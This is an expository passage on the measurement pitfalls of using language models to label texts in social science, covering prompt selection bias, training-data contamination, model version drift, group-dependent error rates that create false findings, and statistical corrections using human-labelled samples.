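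Ambiguous labels are also a poor explanation for the worst failures of prompted models. People agreed on about 92% of the exemplar labels, but GPT-4 missed nine out of ten exemplars with the shortest prompt. The empathy labels cannot be purely ambiguous either, since the encoder learned to predict them.

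## How the choice of prompt, model and test data inflates a score

A classifier's published score can be too high even when every gold label is correct. Researchers often try several prompts, models or data splits and report the best result. The test texts may also have been in the model's training data. A company can also change or withdraw a chat model, after which nobody can run the version that was tested.

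### The best of 20 equal prompts

Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompts for one task and scores each on the same 200 labelled texts. All 20 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.028,

or 2.8 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best prompt will therefore score about 85%, although it would get 80% on new texts. The size of the error depends on the number of prompts and texts:

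| Prompts tried | Overstatement with 200 texts | With 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 5.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 3.2 points |

These figures assume that the prompts make unrelated mistakes, which they don't, because the same model is reading the same texts. If a sarcastic tweet misleads the model under one prompt, it will probably mislead it under most of the others. Shared mistakes like this raise or lower all 20 scores together, so they don't help any one prompt to win. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two prompts, the overstatement shrinks to roughly

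1.87 × 2.8 × √(1 − ρ) points.

For example, two prompts might both give the right label for 76% of the texts and both give a wrong one for 16%, while only one of them gives the right label for the other 8%. Then ρ is 0.75, and the overstatement halves to 2.6 points. That is still more than the encoder's median lead of two points over the best zero-shot models of 2026.

Choosing a model by its score on the test texts also inflates that score. Ibrahim and Zaki chose the best model for each task this way, which probably makes the two-point lead look smaller than it is.

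Lucky choices can inflate an encoder's score too, usually in how the researcher splits the data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, note that RoBERTa can score an F1 of 0.81 on one tenth of a dataset and 0.90 on another. A researcher who tests on only one tenth may get a score several points too high or too low, and one who tries a few splits and keeps the best result will report a score that is too high.

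### "Zero-shot" with 250 labels

A prompt without labelled examples counts as zero-shot even if the researcher chose it by scoring 20 candidates against gold labels. The labels then influence the result, though much less than in fine-tuning. Choosing one of 20 prompts conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information, while fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights. But the score no longer shows what a reader can expect from writing one prompt and labelling nothing. The average score over all 20 prompts would be a better guide.

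Scoring the chosen prompt on new texts keeps a lucky choice from inflating its score, but the labels used to choose the prompt are still part of the method. *Supervised Text Classification with LLM-Generated Training Labels* adjusted GPT-4's prompt on 250 labelled texts for each of 14 social science tasks, then scored it on 1,000 others. GPT-4, which also had a few examples in its prompt, reached a median F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.34 to 0.37 for encoders trained on 250 human labels. With 1,000 labels, DistilBERT (0.64) and BERT (0.62) did slightly better than GPT-4, while RoBERTa (0.55) did worse.

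Rewriting the instructions to raise the score causes another problem if the study compares the model with people, because the human coders worked from the original codebook. A worse form of selection is to keep trying prompts until the study reaches the conclusion the researcher hoped for. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) compare this to p-hacking in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. They found that small changes in wording or model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

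### Six open models on four political tasks

If one set-up were best for every task, researchers could adopt it and stop searching. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, looked for one with six open models of 20 to 72 billion parameters: Qwen 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1. They used four tasks:

- Approval: how far does a speaker in a meeting of EU finance ministers approve of the proposal, on a scale of 1 to 5?
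- Psychological distance: does a sentence from the European Parliament mention environmental impacts, are they specific, and do they seem near or far away?
- Economic sentiment: is a newspaper's account of the US economy positive or negative?
- Manifesto topic: which of eight policy areas does a New Zealand parliamentary speech belong to?

The team fixed the codebook text and its examples before seeing any results. They then varied the model, its size, whether the prompt included the examples, and the style of the prompt. The styles included telling the model that it was an expert political scientist (a persona) and telling it to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought).

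No model was best on every task. Llama 3.1 was best on approval, Qwen 3 on psychological distance, DeepSeek R1 on economic sentiment and GPT-OSS on manifesto topics. Llama was one of the two weakest models on average, so a researcher who chose by average score would have rejected the best model for the approval task.

Averages were just as misleading for prompts. Across models, the persona and chain-of-thought styles changed macro-F1 by close to zero, but some individual changes were very large:

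| Change to the prompt | Model | Task | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add labelled examples | DeepSeek R1 | Psychological distance | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Add a persona | Llama 3.1 | Psychological distance | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Add chain-of-thought | Llama 3.1 | Psychological distance | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Add chain-of-thought | DeepSeek R1 | Economic sentiment | 0.71 | 0.47 |

McLaren and colleagues report that interactions outweigh main effects. A main effect is the average result of a change, and an interaction is how much that result depends on the model and the task. For instance, adding labelled examples raised DeepSeek R1's average score by about 0.05 but lowered the average by about 0.04 for GPT-OSS and 0.03 for Qwen 3, the two models that had done best without them.

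Bigger models were not reliably better either. In the DeepSeek R1 family, the 8-billion-parameter version had the highest average, ahead of versions with up to 70 billion. This may be because the versions were built on different base models. DeepSeek built the 8-billion version on Llama and the next larger ones on Qwen, but the model names in the software McLaren and colleagues used don't show this.

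Chance could easily produce a change of 0.03 or 0.04, though it is a poor explanation for a fall from 0.57 to 0.23. The models ran at temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0, which adds randomness to their answers. Psychological distance, where the scores changed most, also has very few texts in its later steps. Only about 112 of the 1,037 sentences mention environmental impacts, and only about 45 of those are labelled near or far, so a few sentences can change part of the score a lot.

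A researcher who tried all six models in three prompt styles, with and without examples, would have 36 scores to choose from. These results suggest that trying several combinations is sensible, because nobody could have predicted which would score highest. But the researcher would then need to check the highest score on texts that weren't used to choose it.

### The same question in other words

Researchers can also check how much wording matters without any gold labels, by testing whether a model gives the same answers when they reword or repeat the question. Most of these tests use Krippendorff's alpha, treating each prompt or each run as if it were a separate human coder:

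α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With two equally common labels, chance disagreement is 0.5. Two prompts that give the same label on 90% of texts then have an alpha of 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8, the level researchers usually ask of human coders.

In *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, Reiss (April 2023) had GPT-3.5 decide whether 234 German web pages were news. Reiss wrote ten instructions with the same basic meaning and ran each one ten times at each of two temperatures. Two of the instructions differed only in using "rate" and "rating" instead of "classify" and "classification", yet the agreement between their labels, measured by alpha, never exceeded 0.6. Across all pairs of instructions, alpha averaged 0.43 and fell as low as 0.24. Repeating the same instruction at the lower temperature gave an alpha above 0.9, so the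 wording caused most of the disagreement.

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, turned this kind of check into a standard procedure with free software. The prompt stability score has two parts. The first runs the same prompt 30 times and computes alpha across the runs. The second uses a separate paraphrasing model to write ten versions of the prompt and computes alpha across the versions. The software repeats the second part at 25 settings, from close paraphrases to garbled ones. Only the close paraphrases resemble prompts that a researcher might use.

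Barrie and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 tasks, mostly with GPT-3.5. Results were stable for most tasks when the prompt stayed the same. When the prompt was replaced with fairly close paraphrases, agreement fell below 0.8 or varied widely on several tasks, including classifying stance towards Donald Trump, the tone of news articles and the issue that survey respondents thought most important.

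Only part of this instability came from judging the texts differently. On the survey task, agreement rose sharply once the team removed answers that were not valid category codes, so the main fault was in the readout. The news prompt framed the task as a choice between positive and negative but also included a code for neutral. When to use that code was unclear, so a paraphrase could easily change how a model applied it. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, was more stable on three of the four worst tasks. The fourth was to predict how people voted from profiles that left out their politics, and rewording the prompt cannot supply that information.

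Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, measured the effect on accuracy as well. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, ten formal and ten conversational, and ran them at temperature zero on GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model. One task was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. Liu's measure, inter-prompt reliability, starts from the share of the *N* texts to which prompts *i* and *j* give the same label:

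agreement(*i*, *j*) = (number of texts with the same label) / *N*

The mean agreement over all 190 pairs of prompts shows how consistent the labels are, and the standard deviation shows whether some pairs agree much less than others.

| Accuracy over 20 prompts | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.6 | 71.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 57.8 | 75.6 |

GPT-4o mini did best when the prompt told it to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer expected. Its worst score, 26 points lower, came when the prompt asked what kind of answer a person asking the question would expect. Few researchers would have predicted such a large gap from the wording.

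These prompts were not equally good, so the calculation at the start of this section doesn't apply directly. GPT-4o mini's scores had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across prompts, while sampling error with 500 texts is only about two points. Most of the spread therefore comes from real differences between the prompts, and the best prompt's 80.8% is probably only about a point too high. Readers would make a larger error by expecting 80.8% from a single prompt of their own, when they should expect about 72%.

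In Liu's second task, models rated 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. The scores hardly changed with the prompt's wording, and Liu concludes that factual knowledge stabilises a model's answers, but the evidence for this is weak. Liu scored the answers by closeness, which gives partial credit for near misses, and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.76 and Llama 0.71. With 200 statements at each step and evenly spaced steps, always choosing a middle rating would score 0.70. The ratings of individual statements also varied more than the average scores did, and pairs of prompts produced the same rating for only 46 to 71% of the statements.

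### What voting gains

A researcher can reduce this instability by collecting several answers for each text and keeping the most common one. When Reiss did this with repeated runs of the same prompt, agreement between the low and high temperatures rose from 0.75 with single answers to 0.91 with a majority of ten. But the "classify" and "rate" instructions still had an alpha of at most 0.6 after pooling. Repeating one prompt averages out random variation between runs, but not the effect of the prompt's wording.

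Voting over different prompts also addresses the effect of prompt wording. On Liu's question task, average agreement for GPT-4o mini rose from 0.71 with single prompts to nearly 0.90 with votes of five and 0.95 with votes of ten. Mean accuracy rose by about 9% with ten prompts. Some of the gain in agreement may come from shared prompts. Only 20 prompts were available, so two random sets of ten share five on average, which would tend to make their votes match.

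A vote over all the prompts also avoids the selection problem, because the researcher doesn't need labelled texts to choose the best prompt. But labelling costs ten times as much, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the prompts produce.

### Test texts the model has already read

Contamination means that test texts, or their gold labels, were in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally. Researchers post datasets online, often with the labels in the same file, other people copy them, and articles print labelled examples. Companies then train models on large parts of the web. *Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) suggests that contamination might make a model classify older tweets better than recent ones, and that it may partly explain some of the most impressive published accuracies.

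The bias is likely to favour newer chat models over older encoders. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so its pretraining data cannot include a dataset that appeared in 2021, while a 2026 model's may include many copies of it.

A model may have seen a text with its label during training, or only the text. The label would help more, but the text alone can be useful if, for instance, the surrounding web page identified a tweet's author. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) looks for signs that a model has seen the text, and sensibly requires any such test to give different results for contaminated and clean datasets. This requires a comparison set the model is unlikely to have seen, and the study chose GPQA, a collection of newly written science questions, because of its release date. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training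 data to confirm the result.

Even a reliable detection test shows only that the model was trained on the text, not whether that changed the label. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tried to find out by having language models rate papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In a separate memory test, models were given only titles, some from past papers, some from new submissions and some that Guo had invented. Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 of the past papers and was right every time, so its training data clearly included at least the titles and first authors of these papers.

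An older version, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted all 11 past papers that it reported recognising, when about five acceptances would be expected. Memory could explain the difference, but the reports are unreliable because Opus 4.6 also reported recognising papers that first appeared months after its release. It may just be more likely to report recognising a paper that it rates highly. The result is a reason to suspect contamination, but 11 papers are too few to estimate how many points it adds.

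Exposure doesn't guarantee a good score, either. The empathy dataset had been public for years when every prompted model of 2026 failed on it.

The surest way to avoid contamination is to test the model on texts whose labels don't exist yet. Guo's main tests used papers under review in November 2026, before the conference had decided on any of them. Researchers can also use texts written after the model's training ended, as He and colleagues did with scientific abstracts.

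Researchers testing a model on older material can use data that web crawlers cannot reach. The data for all 14 tasks in *Supervised Text Classification with LLM-Generated Training Labels* came from password-protected archives, as did the data for the 27 tasks that *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) repeated with GPT-4. Passwords protect the labels better than the texts, since congressional speeches, for example, are public even if a research team's coding of them is not. GPT-4 came close to the encoders on the 14 protected tasks, so its good results elsewhere can't all be due to memorised labels. How much higher it would have scored on public versions of the same data is unknown.

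### When the model changes

Researchers who fine-tune an encoder can save its weights and get essentially the same labels years later. Researchers who use a closed chat model depend on the company to keep it available. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also point out that OpenAI updates models with "latest" in their names without notice, so two researchers can use the same name a month apart and get different models.

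An unchanged model can vary a little from run to run, even at temperature zero, which should produce the same answer every time. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and because it rounds intermediate results, the total can change slightly. Barrie and colleagues list this among several causes of small changes in the probabilities. If two labels are almost tied, a tiny change is enough to reverse them. The effect on overall scores is usually small at low temperatures. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 for three runs of Gemma 4 on a political advertising task.

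A new version can change far more. Guo gave 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same papers and the same review form, with ratings from 1 to 4. A rating of 3 or 4 counted as acceptance. These are ratings of scientific papers, so they say little about the size of drift on, for example, stance in tweets, but the task is like much social science coding in that a model applies written criteria to a text. On a sample of 24 papers, with up to two excluded for some models, successive versions of Claude Opus accepted these shares:

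| Version | Papers accepted |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 17% |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |

Human reviewers gave these papers a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews. In a larger test on 183 random submissions, the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, and on 60 submissions it fell by 53 points between two Gemini versions. Chance doesn't explain these drops, because rerunning the same version changed the decision on at most five papers. OpenAI's models didn't show a drop this large, accepting between 0% and 29% in every generation.

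The two Opus versions still ranked papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on one set of 57. They differed mostly in how good a paper had to be for them to accept it. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions didn't help. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92%, and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%. A researcher who had validated the February version and switched in September would have been using a very different measure of quality, even with the same prompt.

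Choosing a dated version should prevent such surprises, though one report suggests that it may not always do so. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on agents' preferences in May and June with a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024. The effect was large in May and exactly zero in all eight June runs, which the paper attributes to an unannounced update. But a broken step in the program might also produce eight exact zeros, so this single case is weak evidence.

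Companies also withdraw models, and a rival model may give different answers. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, three leading models used the same rules to judge how far AI could affect various work tasks, and agreement was as low as 57%. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, recommend finding an open model as a backup while the closed one is still available, because anyone can keep a copy of an open model. On each of nine management research tasks, they found at least one open model whose performance did not differ detectably from the best model's. However, a difference of several points can easily go undetected in the samples of 100 to 200 documents they typically recommend. Two models with the same accuracy may also make mistakes on different texts.

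## How labelling errors become false findings

Social scientists usually label texts to compare groups or periods, for instance to see whether one party's tweets are hateful more often than another's. A classifier with the same error rates in both groups makes the difference between them look too small. If its error rates differ between the groups, it can create a difference where none exists, and labelling more texts only makes the false result look more certain.

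### From error rates to a false gap

Suppose that a share *p* of a party's tweets is hateful. The classifier's sensitivity is its recall on the hateful tweets, and its specificity is its recall on the others. It flags the hateful tweets it catches plus the harmless ones it gets wrong, so

observed share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

observed share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p*.

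With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the observed share is 0.10 + 0.70*p*, where *p* is the true share. A party with 20% hateful tweets appears to have 24%, and one with 30% appears to have 31%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the ranking of the parties is still right.

Now suppose that both parties have 20% hateful tweets, but party B often quotes slurs in order to condemn them, and the classifier flags many of these tweets:

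| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Hateful tweets flagged, per 1,000 tweets | 160 | 160 |
| Harmless tweets flagged, per 1,000 tweets | 40 | 120 |
| Observed share | 20% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 84% |

The classifier is 88% accurate overall, but its labels produce a false 8-point gap between the parties. The gap is about four standard errors from zero with 1,000 tweets per party, and about 13 with 10,000.

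A researcher can solve the equation for *p* only if she knows the error rates for each party separately. Suppose she instead measures specificity on a sample that mixes the parties and gets the average, 0.90. Correcting both parties with that figure gives 14% for party A and 26% for party B, so the false gap grows from 8 to 11 percentage points.

### A correct share from wrong labels

Errors can also cancel out. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three open models with 7 billion parameters on tweets about touchy subjects. Kotte was looking for social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable. These are the results with a plain prompt, in percent:

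| | Human labels | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets missed | | 31.6 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Harmless tweets flagged as hateful | | 23.9 | 60.4 | 53.3 |
| Estimated share of hate speech | 43.0 | 43.0 | 75.2 | 70.6 |
| Estimated share opposing abortion | 67.5 | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

Zephyr missed almost a third of the hateful tweets and flagged almost a quarter of the harmless ones, yet its estimate of the share of hate speech is exactly right. The two kinds of error cancel in the formula (0.684 × 0.43 + 0.239 × 0.57 = 0.43), but with these error rates they do so only when the true share is about 43%. If hate speech fell to 10% of tweets the following year and the error rates stayed the same, Zephyr's estimate would be 28%. A researcher who had validated only the first year's total would miss more than half of the decline.

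On abortion, all three models labelled too few tweets as opposed and too many as taking no side. None of the other prompts Kotte tried fixed this. Mistral's estimate of the share opposed came closest to the true figure, at 53.9%, when the prompt let it reason first. Adding a reminder about safety and fairness lowered the estimate from 43.9% to 37.1%.

Social desirability is only one possible explanation. A model that misses implied stances would also choose "none" too often, and Kotte had no test to separate the two causes. The hate-speech errors went in opposite directions in different models, so social desirability could explain them only if the "acceptable" answer meant avoiding accusations for Zephyr and flagging anything suspect for Mistral. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. The measurements are more useful than the explanation, because they show that switching from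 Zephyr to Mistral mid-project would make hate speech appear to rise by 32 points.

### How "you" makes long arguments look toxic

Current models can produce false trends too. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested the common belief that online comments become more toxic deeper in a chain of replies. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments from news sites, which crowd workers had already rated for toxicity. Most earlier evidence came from automatic tools, usually Google's Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026.

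Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply when measured with the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points when measured with Haiku's.

The cause is largely the word "you". Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%. People address each other more in replies. A second-person word appears in 23% of the harmless comments that start a thread and 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku's specificity therefore falls with depth in the thread, just as it fell from party A to party B.

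Haiku flagged 22% of all comments and the crowd only 7.6%, but a lower threshold for toxicity does not fully explain Haiku's false trend. Yue and Vance had Haiku and Sonnet 5.5 rate comments from 0 to 100, then counted only as many as the crowd had flagged. Both models still distorted the trend, by 0.39 and 0.49 points per level. Rewriting "you" in the third person, with the rest of the comment unchanged, removed two thirds of Haiku's false rise, which is strong evidence that the second-person wording caused much of the rise. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to, which ought to help, made the distortion larger.

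The researcher could not have caught this error by comparing agreement scores. When both models flagged as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku's ratings agreed with the crowd's better than Gemma 3 27B's did (kappa 0.31 against 0.26). Yet toxicity rose with depth under Haiku's labels and fell under both Gemma's and the crowd's. Yue and Vance also prove that even a kappa of 0.9 at the crowd's flag rate is compatible with any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. Correcting Haiku's labels with its overall error rates more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points, for the same reason that the mixed-sample correction widened the gap between the two parties.

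### When the more accurate annotator does more harm

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show the same problem in a simulated drug trial with 10,000 patients. An annotator reads each patient's notes and records whether there was a side effect. The drug's true effect is a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
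| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. The other two have nearly identical accuracy, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous, so accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them. This applies to fine-tuned encoders as much as to prompted models. An encoder with a higher macro-F1 can still give a worse comparison if its errors differ more between the groups.

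Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight open models. The first study was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in American elementary schools. When humans scored the pupils' essays, the programme had an effect of 0.44 on writing about social studies. When the models scored them, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. GPT-OSS-120B's scores correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, but gave a fairly modest effect. Gemma 3 27B's scores gave the largest effect, though their correlation with the human scores was only 0.65.

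All eight models found a positive effect, so this conclusion held. Bias against the treated pupils' essays could explain the shortfall. If the effects are in standard deviations, ordinary noise could also explain it, because noisier scores have a larger standard deviation. But noise alone would not easily explain why a model with a lower correlation came closer to the original result.

In the second study, crowd workers had labelled reports from Russian state television, and their labels showed officials appearing more often in connection with good economic news than bad, a difference of about 0.24. Labels from some models reproduced this difference, but those from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B reversed its sign. Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on half of the news fragments, probably because they were applying different ideas of what it means to attribute news to an official. The crowd workers'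 result may not be right either.

The title refers to another result, that leading models with similar scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning still disagreed on 16 to 38% of the questions. Disagreement in this range doesn't mean that the models have little in common, because two models that are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would disagree on at least 42% of questions. The two re-analyses are better evidence that a good benchmark score doesn't make models interchangeable in research.

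### When the label is the explanation

Researchers also use labels as explanatory variables rather than outcomes, for instance to compare the pay of jobs that a model labels as remote with the pay of other jobs. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) makes this comparison using LinkedIn postings. The model's labels passed a precision check, but the model tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs, and the estimated pay gap was almost 40% too small.

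In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 jobs are remote and pay $100,000 on average, while the rest average $80,000. A model finds 1,200 of the remote jobs with 95% precision. If the jobs it missed were unrelated to pay, the estimated gap would be about $17,000 instead of $20,000. But if the 800 jobs it missed pay $106,000 on average and the 1,200 it found pay $96,000, the jobs labelled remote average $95,200, the others average $82,400, and the estimated gap falls to $12,800. Checking precision can't reveal this problem because it involves reading only the jobs labelled remote. Farahat's remedy is to have people check a random sample from both labelled groups without seeing the model's label.

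Unreadable answers and refusals can cause the same kind of bias. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a paper on models that predict people's demographic group from their names, points out that accuracy figures usually leave out refusals. If the people a model refuses to classify differ in income from the rest, for example, a comparison of incomes among those it does classify will be wrong.

Language models can still improve on the method they replace. Researchers in the United States often estimate a person's race from their surname and neighbourhood. That method tends to label minority residents of wealthier areas as white, which makes racial gaps look too small. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), labels from language models weakened the link between errors and neighbourhood, nearly halving it for Black voters across three states. They also gave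 the most accurate estimates of racial gaps for outcomes tied to geography. The older method's errors depended directly on where a person lived, which is information a language model need not use.

### How often do model labels change a conclusion?

The largest count comes from Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, and collected 13 million labels. From these tasks they made 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing statements on the economy than Labour ones. They grouped the texts by information from the original data, such as party or gender, for about half of the hypotheses, and by a keyword for the rest.

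For each hypothesis, the team ran one logistic regression with the human labels and one with a model's labels. They then compared the conclusions at the usual significance level of 0.05, treating the human result as correct. They distinguished four errors:

- Type I: the model's labels show a significant difference, and the human labels don't.
- Type II: the human labels show a significant difference, and the model's don't.
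- Type S: both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- Type M: both show a significant difference in the same direction, but of different sizes.

The study's headline measure combines the first three:

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2

The Type I rate is the share of errors among hypotheses for which the human labels give no significant result, and the other two rates are shares of the hypotheses for which they do. Dividing by two therefore gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight, regardless of how many there are of each.

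| Labels from | Type I | Type II | Type S | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The strongest models led to the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half, hardly better than labels assigned at random. Random labels rarely produce a false positive, because their errors are unrelated to the groups being compared, but GPT-4o's labels produced one for a quarter of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average.

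High scores did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a model with a weighted F1 of 0.93 had a risk of 50%. The team also made artificial labels by adding random errors to the human labels until their F1 matched that of a model's labels. On several tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than the artificial ones, as one would expect if the models' errors differ between groups.

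Some of these errors reflect only small differences in results. If the human labels give a *p*-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, for example, this counts as a false positive. False positives were most common in such borderline cases, where the rate reached nearly 70%. A second set of human labels would also have changed some of those conclusions. But errors remained common well away from the threshold, so borderline cases cannot account for all of the 31%.

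The 31% figure also describes models from 2025 or earlier, which had to answer within 20 tokens and so had little room to reason. The best models of 2026 may well do better. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known findings about language models and found that 44% had largely disappeared in newer ones. Those that lasted were mostly about models' preferences and judgements, which are closer to text labelling than the arithmetic and letter-counting mistakes that newer models no longer make. The results with Haiku 5.5 show that at least one problem of this kind still exists, but they cover only one subject, so they cannot provide an updated figure.

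### Average risk and the worst available setting

In the study's regression predicting when a model's labels lead to a wrong conclusion, prompt features account for less than 1% of the explained variation. This seems to contradict the study's finding that, for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one.

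The first result is about average risk. Suppose two prompts each give a false positive for 26 of 100 hypotheses, with no overlap. Their average risk is the same, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation. But a researcher who can pick either prompt after seeing the results can get a false positive for 52 of the hypotheses.

The second result concerns whether at least one combination of model and prompt gives a false positive. Each task had 18 models and five to seven prompts, or 90 to 126 combinations. If each combination had a 26% chance of a false positive and their errors were unrelated, trying ten would be enough to find one 95% of the time. Real combinations share many errors, so it would take more than ten. With only the seven best models, at least one combination gave a false positive for 69.7% of these hypotheses.

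The small percentage also reflects only part of the effect of prompt wording. The regression's only prompt variables were whether the prompt included examples and whether it was detailed or brief, so differences between paraphrases were ignored. The model's F1 was a separate predictor, which absorbs part of any benefit from a better prompt. All the predictors together explained only 15% of the variation. The study is therefore poor evidence that wording is unimportant, even on average.

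Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tried to make such searches harder. They propose that a researcher publish the prompt and analysis in advance, then run them on the next suitable model to be released, which nobody can have tuned the prompt for. They tested 11 settings on 20 models from August 2025 to May 2026, using two tasks where the right answer was "no effect". In both tasks, about 73% of the settings that produced a false effect with one model did not produce one with the next.

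For one of the tasks, this is very weak evidence. Models read two days of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories, and the study counted a false effect if they chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 people. A fair coin tossed 100 times would land heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. The models reached 53 in about a quarter of the settings. Statistical significance would have required 59. If these effects were due to chance, most would disappear with the next model whether or not the method worked.

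In the other, more informative task, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, so any positive answer was presumably wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 11 to 13 of them AI-written when given batches of ten, and none when given one review at a time. The next model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged none in the one batch setting where it gave valid answers. The latest versions of Claude Opus and GPT flagged at most two in any setting. These results are encouraging for newer models, but they concern the overall share of reviews labelled AI-written, not a comparison between groups.

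### Correcting the estimate with a human sample

If people also label a random sample of the texts, a researcher can use a model's labels without assuming they are right. The researcher uses the sample to estimate how far the average of the model's labels is off, then subtracts that error.

This is the idea of prediction-powered inference. For an average over *N* texts, of which people label *n*, the estimate is

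corrected mean = (1/*N*) Σ *ŷ*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ (*ŷ*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)

where *ŷ* is the model's label and *y* is the human one, with 1 for hateful and 0 for not hateful. The first sum runs over all the texts and the second over the human-labelled sample.

Of 10,000 tweets from party B, 20% were hateful, but the model reported 28%. People label a random sample of 500. In that sample, the model flagged 142 tweets, including 59 false alarms, and missed 21 hateful ones. It therefore overstated the hateful share by (59 − 21) / 500 = 0.076. Subtracting this error from the reported share gives 0.280 − 0.076 = 0.204, or 20.4%. Applying the same correction to party A removes most of the false gap between the parties. The rest is sampling error, which shrinks as people label more tweets.

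Design-based supervised learning instead corrects each text's label. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, write the corrected label as

*ỹ*ᵢ = *ĝ*ᵢ + (*r*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ) × (*y*ᵢ − *ĝ*ᵢ)

where *ĝ*ᵢ is a prediction of the human label, *r*ᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and *π*ᵢ is the probability that the text entered the human sample. The method normally computes *ĝ* with a small extra model that learns from the human labels, but here it can simply be the language model's label.

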